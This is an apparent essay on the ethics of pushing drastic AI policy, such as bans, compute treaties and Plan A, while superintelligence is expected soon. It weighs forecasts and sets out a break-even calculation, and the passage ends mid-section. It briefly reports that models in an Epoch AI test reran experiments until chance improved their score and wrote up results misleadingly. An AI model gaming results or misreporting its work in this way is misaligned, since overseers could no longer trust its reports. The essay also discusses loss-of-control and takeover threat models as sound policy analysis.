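# The ethics of advocating AI policy when superintelligence is expected soon

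## What the advocates propose and why it needs defending

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it, but many of the leading AI companies say they intend to, and some people who study the field expect them to succeed within a few years. Some of these people also think it could well lead to human extinction or permanently concentrate power among very few people. They have drafted policies to stop or slow the work, including treaties, controls on computer chips and bans on some kinds of research. These policies would count as extreme in ordinary times. They raise ethical questions as much as policy ones, about whether an expected emergency can justify them and what their advocates owe to people who do not expect it.

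In this debate, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It need not be superintelligent. Cheap software that matched a competent professional at most desk work would probably qualify. Compute means the specialised chips, and the processing they do, that developers use to train and run AI. Nearly every proposal involves compute because inspectors can look for it. Only a few factories make the chips, and large collections of them need big buildings and a great deal of electricity.

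The default path is how AI development would go if nobody adopted the proposal under discussion. The advocates worry about a version in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and the world goes from roughly normal to having superintelligence in a year or two. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion. The advocates think it is dangerous because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intended and being able to confirm that it has them.

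### A prohibition and a draft treaty

The simplest proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, have signed it since October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, gives two conditions for lifting the ban in its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Scientists would have to reach a broad consensus that developers will build a superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there would have to be "strong public buy-in". The ban would therefore stay if every expert thought a superintelligence safe but the public still did not want one. The Statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure a consensus. In the institute's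 own polling, reported in the forum post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, 64% of people agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo.

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, described what such a ban would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until alignment is solved, potentially for decades. People could still use existing AI.

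The draft limits training by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. By the researchers' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit.

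The coalition would have to know where the chips are to enforce the ceiling. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover even fairly small firms but not home computers.

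Limits on chips alone would not be enough, since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade the monitoring. Interviews with scientists and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the ban. The coalition would impose sanctions and visa bans on states that refused to join and, if those failed, would disrupt the offending project. The researchers insist on global coverage because they think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone.

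Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their proposed agreement: forgone benefits from AI, some new opportunities for authoritarian rule (though fewer, they think, than on the current trajectory), the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

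### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, released a more elaborate proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in extinction or irreversible concentration of power and that Vice President JD Vance read, as Axios' *First look* (2026) noted. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but the group's announcement post, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the outside blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which is fair but incomplete.

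Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the plan with five others, explained its four principles in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is buying time. Governments would forbid developers to hand AI research over to AI at full speed, so that progress continued at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. The second is research transparency. Developers would publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including the training methods and the values they try to instil, but data centres that serve customers would stay private. The third is wide diffusion, which means letting companies in several countries catch up with the leaders so that no single firm or government holds the only powerful AI. Kokotajlo expects diffusion to follow largely from the first two principles.

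The last principle, reversibility, addresses a problem the plan creates. During a ten-year delay, the world would keep making chips. If the deal collapsed and the race resumed, the racers would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had, and the intelligence explosion would go faster than if there had been no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* takes its title from this stockpile.

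The authors propose mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each party to a deal can disable the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down. In Forethought's description, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need a steady supply of encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would build its data centres in Canada. Each government could then destroy its rival's machines without attacking its rival's territory, which the authors hope would avoid starting a war.

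None of this works unless each side knows where the other's chips are. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how they would find out. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments would order those firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would trace most of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of them. The governments would then move the chips to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country could install monitoring devices and make sure that nobody tampered with them. The devices do not exist yet, and Alexander estimates that they would take one to two years to develop. According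 to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The missing 1.5% helps explain why the plan stops at 2040. The plan's worst case is that each government hides those chips and trains a secret military AI on them. By its calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive. Treaties also break down or expire. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. And hardware keeps improving, so a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous system.

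Life would still change quickly during the delay. In the story, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability through the early 2030s, then halt in the middle of the decade, when AI equals top human experts. They keep huge numbers of these systems in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies monitors them, and put many of them to work on alignment. Meanwhile, the economy roughly doubles every year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend from the new wealth supports everyone else. The halt can continue if alignment remains unsolved.

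The alternatives also have letters. Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", is an unrestrained race. In Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States regulates its companies but never so strictly that China overtakes them, which leaves room for a few months of extra caution at most. Plan B adds measures against Chinese AI, possibly including sabotage. Plan S is a shutdown, a long halt to work towards superintelligence in which people keep the AI they already have. The MIRI draft falls under Plan S. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States first tries to negotiate but fails because it will not let China verify American compliance.

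Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose medians ranged from 2028 to 2033. Kokotajlo thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of their AI on the current course. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it ends without catastrophe. He compares the plan to Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends it because he thinks the other options are worse.

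### What governments now call for

No major government has endorsed anything on this scale, though some official language has moved closer. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and it has four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The speech drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security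 Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Plan A is meant to prevent the danger Burnham described, but his guardrails include no ceiling on training and no delay.

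Talks between the United States and China are fairly new. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a safety channel, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a formal dialogue would meet by November. The dialogue's name is misleading, because the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An official who uses the term may therefore mean any AI.

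At their talks in Shenzhen that November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed on one thing, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In the same remarks, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the military pledge would work. The pledge also covers only who orders an attack, which falls far short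 of joint inspection of data centres.

### Certain costs and a disputed danger

If governments adopted the MIRI draft, it would start to harm some people at once. Scientists would lose the freedom to pursue certain questions, investors would lose money, and sick people would wait longer for any treatment that a better AI might have found. Nobody could opt out, because the ban fails unless it covers everyone, including billions of people whose governments would have no seat on the council that runs it. Plan A is gentler, and it forecasts a richer 2030s than most economists would predict. That abundance depends on the same forecast as the danger. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is heading only for some modest innovations in the 2040s.

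The danger is much harder to estimate than the costs. In a 2023 survey of researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is alarming for any technology, though most respondents put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues answer that even 10% is intolerable, and that societies already impose strict rules, in the nuclear industry for instance, against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is strong, but the evidence for the two risks differs. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor partly from decades of running reactors. Nobody has ever run a superintelligence, so a 10% chance of extinction is a judgement that other informed people can reject without having miscalculated.

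The record of past attempts to stop technologies also counts against the advocates. Alexander, who supports Plan A, calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets", one that has tended to cause avoidable poverty and death. He adds that everyone who has stood in the way of a technology believed their own case was the exception, so a rule against doing it "unless it's justified" rules out nothing. The advocates must show why this case differs, and they have no earlier disaster of the same kind to point to. They also think it would be unsafe to wait for one. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, the evidence that would settle the dispute would come too late to act on.

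## Stating the forecast and how much depends on it

People who advocate Plan A or a shutdown argue that their measures are worth the drawbacks if superintelligence is coming soon and is as dangerous as they believe. Most of them openly acknowledge that their case depends on these conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects superintelligence soon, does so most bluntly in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He tells readers who don't expect it soon that they should "absolutely not want to implement Plan A", or anything like it, and that they should say so plainly. He thinks such a plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. He does not endorse Plan A as written, though he wants people to take it seriously and work on it.

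The case for Plan A depends on more than superintelligence arriving soon. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom Mowshowitz quotes, lists its assumptions as extremely rapid AI progress, an alignment problem that is currently very difficult, AI that can readily replace human work throughout the economy, and good government at the global level. Masley calls himself agnostic about all of them, but he was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions once he granted them. Someone can therefore reject Plan A by rejecting one of these assumptions, without disagreeing about ethics.

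### Forecasts that call for opposite policies

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found Plan A so implausible that he was not sure where to start. In a post reproduced by Mowshowitz, he describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who do not. Lee thinks each side holds its intuition so deeply that it can hardly believe the other is serious. He doubts what a very intelligent machine could do, and only partly when it will arrive. An AI might beat every human at every written test and still need years of laboratory work to develop a drug, or other people's money and permission to build a factory. Evidence that models keep getting smarter will do little to persuade someone who thinks this way, and Mowshowitz admits that he has not yet found an argument that works.

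*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the sceptical forecast. They call AI "normal" to compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They argue that a new AI method has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and firms have to reorganise their work around it. Each step takes longer than the one before, and regulators slow it further in fields like medicine. In their view, this gives people time to notice and correct problems.

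This forecast leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different policy. They worry mainly that people will use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare, attacks on democracy and, most commonly, business practices that widen inequality. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from such harms, partly by making powerful AI widely available. In their view, drastic restrictions would weaken resilience by leaving the technology with a few companies and states.

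Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think governments can compromise between the two forecasts. Restricting access to advanced AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would strengthen monopolies if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, would help in that case but might release a system nobody could control. A compromise could easily fail under both forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for measures such as transparency, which reduce risk under either forecast.

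Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees that the two forecasts call for incompatible policies, but he does not know which forecast is correct. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that he would side with Plan A's detractors if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. If he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, he would be closer to the plan's supporters. He considers the plan naive, but in that case he would consider every other option "naive squared".

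Buterin also thinks the plan's critics are inconsistent. They call the plan naive about international cooperation and a threat to freedom, but in his view they don't think it naive to assume that the arrival of superintelligence will go well, and they do not seem to worry about how much power it would concentrate. He thinks their position makes total sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030. This criticism is fair to those who accept the forecast and still dislike the plan, but it does not apply to Lee, who rejects the forecast outright.

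### The evidence in late 2026

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

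Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Rapid technical progress with little economic change is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

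Kokotajlo's group has also checked its own record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. They expected progress to be faster than it was, but their error was much smaller than that of most people, who expected it to be slower. A good record on benchmarks and revenue is still weak support for a forecast about superintelligence, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of that kind.

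That forecast depends above all on whether AI can take over AI research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to see what happens inside AI developers, and the company plans to bring in independent evaluators who could check them.

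METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already had unusual access to Anthropic. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, and he notes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several readings.

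A test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), provides contrary evidence. The group asked two leading models to invent a new way of training AI after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up their results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still could not match the human method.

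This is good evidence that AI could not run a research programme alone in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028. It covers one problem and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast. The Epoch and Anthropic findings can both be right, because a company may speed up a great deal by letting AI do the coding and experiments while people choose the ideas.

Other tests show a similar gap between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and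 colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Results on ordinary office work are mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The best model scored 65% on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial.

The most direct challenge to the fast forecast concerns METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. It has doubled about every four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of this trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41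 times as long as those observed at Google.

A 33-fold gap would put real work only about 20 months behind the tests if both followed the same curve, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows 33-fold in that time. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, so the gap is widening, though four months is a short period from which to judge a growth rate. The trend in the tests looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The measured horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is far too little to explain a factor of 33. The rest of Naam's gap probably exists because real work is messier than the tests.

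In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions. This already casts doubt on the prediction, but it may still hold, because AI forecasters are not yet far ahead. On evidence like this, a well-informed person could still put the chance of superintelligence within a few years well above or well below one half.

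### A break-even calculation

Many people are unsure whether superintelligence will arrive soon, and they get no guidance from advice to support the plan if they expect it and oppose the plan if they don't. The calculation below shows how confident someone would have to be to justify supporting the plan. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure them.

Treat the loss in a catastrophe as 1 and express everything else as a fraction of it. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence is coming during the years when the plan would be in force. Let *B* be the plan's net benefit if it is coming, and *c* the plan's cost if it is not. The expected benefit is then *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*, so the plan pays when

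*pB* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*B* + *c*).

Suppose that superintelligence has a 55% chance of causing catastrophe on the default path and a 15% chance under the plan. The first figure fits Kokotajlo's view that humans will more likely than not lose control, and the second is his estimate for Plan A. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the plan averts an expected loss of 0.40 if superintelligence is coming. Suppose also that the plan's ordinary costs, such as inspections and slower products, are 0.02 whether or not it is coming. Then *B*, the net benefit if superintelligence is coming, is 0.38, and *c*, the cost if it isn't, is 0.02. The threshold is 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%, so somebody who gives superintelligence a 10% chance should favour the plan.

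Now suppose that the offices that license chips and inspect data centres would also make a lasting tyranny more likely, and that this risk raises *c* to 0.20. The plan has the same downsides in both worlds, so *B* falls to 0.20 and the threshold becomes 50%. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 40% should support the plan in the first case and oppose it in the second, even though their forecast hasn't changed.

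The table gives the threshold for a wider range of assumptions.

| Cost of the plan, in either world | Plan cuts the risk of catastrophe by 40 points | By 20 points | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 50% | Never pays |
| 0.20 | 50% | Never pays | Never pays |

Much of the public argument is about the cost in the left-hand column. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggests that reactions to such proposals depend less on expectations of powerful AI than on whom people most fear: AI systems, companies or governments. Mowshowitz replies that the reactions should depend mostly on whether a person expects superintelligence. He has noticed that the people who equate controls on compute with dystopia are largely the same people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, and he suspects that either their fear of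 government influences their forecast or something else influences both. People who fear AI most also have a motive to play down the dangers of new government powers. Mowshowitz himself considers the costs "quite real" in a world without superintelligence, and he does not think it obvious that a modest probability of superintelligence is enough to justify the plan.

If a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, a total harm of 0.20 means that the plan raises the chance of tyranny by 18 percentage points, on top of ordinary harms of 0.02. If tyranny would be half as bad, the increase has to be 36 points. Critics who grant an even chance of superintelligence but reject the plan because of the risk of tyranny need to believe in an increase of about that size. But advocates cannot ignore the risk, because an increase of only three points raises the threshold from 5% to 12.5%.

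The harm done if the forecast is wrong also varies from plan to plan. If AI were never going to reach the level of top human experts, Plan A's ceiling would do no harm, and the plan's drawbacks would be the monitoring and the powers behind it. MIRI's draft, with its much lower ceiling, would restrict useful products from the first day. A sceptic about superintelligence therefore has more reason to oppose MIRI's draft than Plan A.

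People who agree about *p* and *c* can still disagree about how much a plan reduces the danger. Mowshowitz accepts a critic's point that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need the extra time but easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart. If alignment is easy, the default path is fairly safe and the plan would prevent little harm. If it is nearly impossible, the plan mostly delays the catastrophe. Nate Soares of MIRI leans towards the second view. He doubts that Plan A would work as written and values it mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose a shutdown. The stockpile of chips that would build up during the delay is another reason to move right in the table.

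### Tiny probabilities and guessed ones

Many people are suspicious of multiplying a probability by an enormous loss, and Pascal's mugging is a well-known example of how this can go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you an astronomical reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however unlikely you think the reward is, he can name one large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A rule that lets him win must be flawed. Critics say that warnings of extinction work the same way, because the stakes are so vast that no amount of doubt can outweigh them.

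This objection does not apply to an advocate whose estimate is high. The mugger relies on the size of the reward to make up for a negligible probability. Kokotajlo thinks catastrophe is more likely than not on the present course, and even the 10% that Scher and colleagues call intolerable is far higher than the chance of a house fire, which people routinely insure against. Anyone who finds these estimates absurd has to dispute the estimates themselves, since almost any sensible way of making decisions would take a 10% chance of extinction seriously.

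The illustrative calculation also gives a reason to refuse Pascal's mugger. If the chance of superintelligence were one in a million, a plan that cut the risk by 40 points would have an expected benefit of 0.0000004, and its ordinary cost of 0.02 would be 50,000 times as large. The result changes if an advocate counts everyone who might ever live. Suppose this makes the catastrophe a million times worse while the plan's ordinary costs stay the same. The threshold then falls from 5% to one in 20 million. Almost any forecast would justify almost any restriction, and the comparison with Pascal's mugging would be fair. (The harm from a lasting tyranny would grow too, because it would also blight those future lives.) An advocate who relies on a substantial probability can leave out the distant future and still have a case. One who tells a convinced sceptic that a one-in-a-million chance is enough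 does not deserve the sceptic's support, and Mowshowitz advises such sceptics to oppose the plan.

The second objection is that expected value is the wrong tool when the probabilities are guesses. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as with dice, from uncertainty, where they don't. Superintelligence is a case of uncertainty, and multiplying one guess by another can make the result look more reliable than the guesses behind it.

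Governments cannot avoid guessing at probabilities. They decide about wars and new diseases without known odds, and a decision can depend on a probability even if nobody writes it down. A wide range can also be precise enough to decide on a plan. Suppose the chance of superintelligence is known only to lie between 10% and 90%, and a plan would cut the risk of harm by 40 percentage points if superintelligence arrived. Count the harm as 1. If the plan costs 0.02, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of superintelligence is above 5%, which covers the whole range, so a more precise forecast would not change the decision. If the plan costs 0.20, the threshold is 50%, and the calculation cannot settle whether the plan is worthwhile.

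The objection is strongest against the other numbers. Forecasters have some record of predicting how fast AI improves, but none of predicting how far a treaty would reduce the risk of extinction or increase the risk of tyranny. Both are conditional forecasts, about what would follow if governments did something they may never do. Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which have so far shown their skill on more ordinary questions. The 15% in the worked example comes from Kokotajlo, the plan's principal author. He deserves credit for his candour about the remaining danger, but a government would want estimates from people with less invested in the answer. And an expected-value calculation doesn't settle the question if a small change in a guess reverses the result.

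### Measures that suit either forecast

Some policies would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. Buterin has spent years promoting a set of them called d/acc (defensive acceleration), which aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anybody power over them. His list, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes mathematical methods for proving that software has no flaws, better cryptography, secure and open hardware, defences against pandemics, reliable supplies of food and other basics, and better ways for the public to find out what is true. Hackers and epidemics are threats in a world of normal technology too, so *c* is negative in the calculation, and these measures are worth adopting at any value of *p*, with no threshold to meet.

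Openness about AI research probably belongs on the same list. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency under either forecast, and Plan A makes it a principle. Naam, who considers Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism, also wants more transparency and favours third-party audits. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who does not accept everything in the plan, praised its push for transparency and wider diffusion. The agreement has limits, since an auditor's report discloses much less than the publication of training methods. But legislators could start with audits without first settling when superintelligence will arrive.

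Mowshowitz approves of Buterin's list but thinks it would not be enough if superintelligence came. Defences of this kind make familiar attacks harder, but they do not slow the automation of AI research or solve alignment. They also depend on defenders roughly keeping up with attackers, which would be hard against a superintelligence. Buterin himself raises the possibility that humanity's "hard power" would drop to zero if AI did every task better than people. An AI would then not need to break through any defences, because people would already depend on it for everything the defences protected.

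The defences also don't remove the need to decide about a slowdown, since a government can have both. Plan A already sets aside a small part of its new wealth for defensive technology. But the defences can make a slowdown less valuable. If they cut the risk of catastrophe on the default path from 55% to 45% and left the risk under the plan at 15%, the plan would avert 30 percentage points of risk instead of 40. With a cost of 0.02, its threshold would rise from 5% to about 7%, which would change few minds. With a cost of 0.20, it would rise from 50% to about 67%. Buterin, who does not claim that his programme avoids the trade-off, remains open to a slowdown and suggests that the two sides agree in advance on which events would justify one.

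## Comparing a proposal with what happens without it

Advocates of a treaty to delay superintelligence argue that life won't go on much as before without one, so the treaty shouldn't be judged reckless by comparison with that future. They say that people can roughly foresee what will happen without a treaty, and that some of those people could change it. On this view, those who could change it but knowingly don't have made a choice, and they must defend its results just as they would have to defend the results of a treaty.

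The argument shows only that a government needs reasons for leaving AI companies alone, just as it needs reasons for regulating them. It might have excellent reasons, such as doubting the forecast or expecting its own regulators to do more harm than the technology.

The weakest step in the argument concerns who can change the path. Plan A needs China's consent, so an American president can propose it but can't simply choose it. Proposing the plan has far fewer downsides than carrying it out, but it also prevents much less harm, since China may refuse. A voter can change even less, and bears less responsibility.

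### What would happen instead

Kokotajlo told Alexander that he meant Plan A partly as a minimum standard for other proposals. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that when a politician proposes to ban data centres, weaken safety rules or retrain workers, readers should ask where the policy leads and whether the outcome is as good as Plan A's. If it isn't, they should demand something better. When a critic objected to the plan's loose arrangements for international decisions, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one that worked.

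Alexander also asks opponents what they expect a government to do once an AI crisis is obvious. He draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change comes only in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Mowshowitz gives the pandemic as an example in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In January 2020, long lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments seemed unthinkable, but governments adopted them within months. He thinks more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable.

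Whether governments would react strongly to a crisis affects the comparison more than either side tends to notice. If they would, the default path includes their reaction, which might be a hurried nationalisation or an attack on a rival's data centres. Critics who fear state power then have to compare Plan A's inspectors with whatever frightened officials would improvise. But advocates can't describe the default path as an uninterrupted race, because an improvised response might also avert some of the danger.

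Mowshowitz makes a more general version of the argument. He argues that if people can collectively steer the development of AI, they will have to do it through governments or through private people and organisations. If neither steers, competition will determine how AI develops. He expects firms and states to hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will lose to those that don't. Eventually the AIs would be in charge without having tricked or attacked anyone, and he thinks nobody could undo it by then.

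This logic is too neat. Courts, customers, insurers and professional bodies each influence a technology a little, and the result can be tolerable even though nobody planned it. Mowshowitz accepts that a mostly hands-off approach has worked very well in the past, although it needed a lot of specific steering. His conclusion depends on a forecast that AI will become so much better than people at making decisions that these weaker influences fail, so someone who expects AI to remain a tool has no reason to accept that conclusion.

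Mowshowitz also accuses Naam of unfairly comparing Plan A with a world that develops AI at full speed and suffers no serious harm. Naam does expect something close to that world, because he thinks diminishing returns make a runaway intelligence explosion improbable, so his comparison follows from his forecast. It would be a mistake for anyone who shared Mowshowitz's forecast.

Advocates can make the opposite mistake by comparing a realistic default path with an ideal version of their plan. Alexander acknowledges that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they really might. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the United States doesn't act as one person. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need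 the Senate's consent. Winning an election on AI would not give a president the staff or the legal authority to carry out the plan.

In the earlier illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 55% on the default path and 15% under the plan. Suppose the 15% figure applies only if the deal holds, the deal has an even chance of collapsing, and the chips stockpiled in the meantime would then raise the risk to 65%. The average risk under the plan is then 40%, so the plan averts 15 percentage points of risk instead of 40. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, thinks the plan would still do well if governments carried out only part of it or did so badly, because verification and transparency provide most of the benefit. If he is right, the loss would be smaller.

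### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. A defender of the default path could similarly argue that a government banning research harms the people who would have benefited from it, whereas a government that leaves companies alone merely allows whatever harm they cause.

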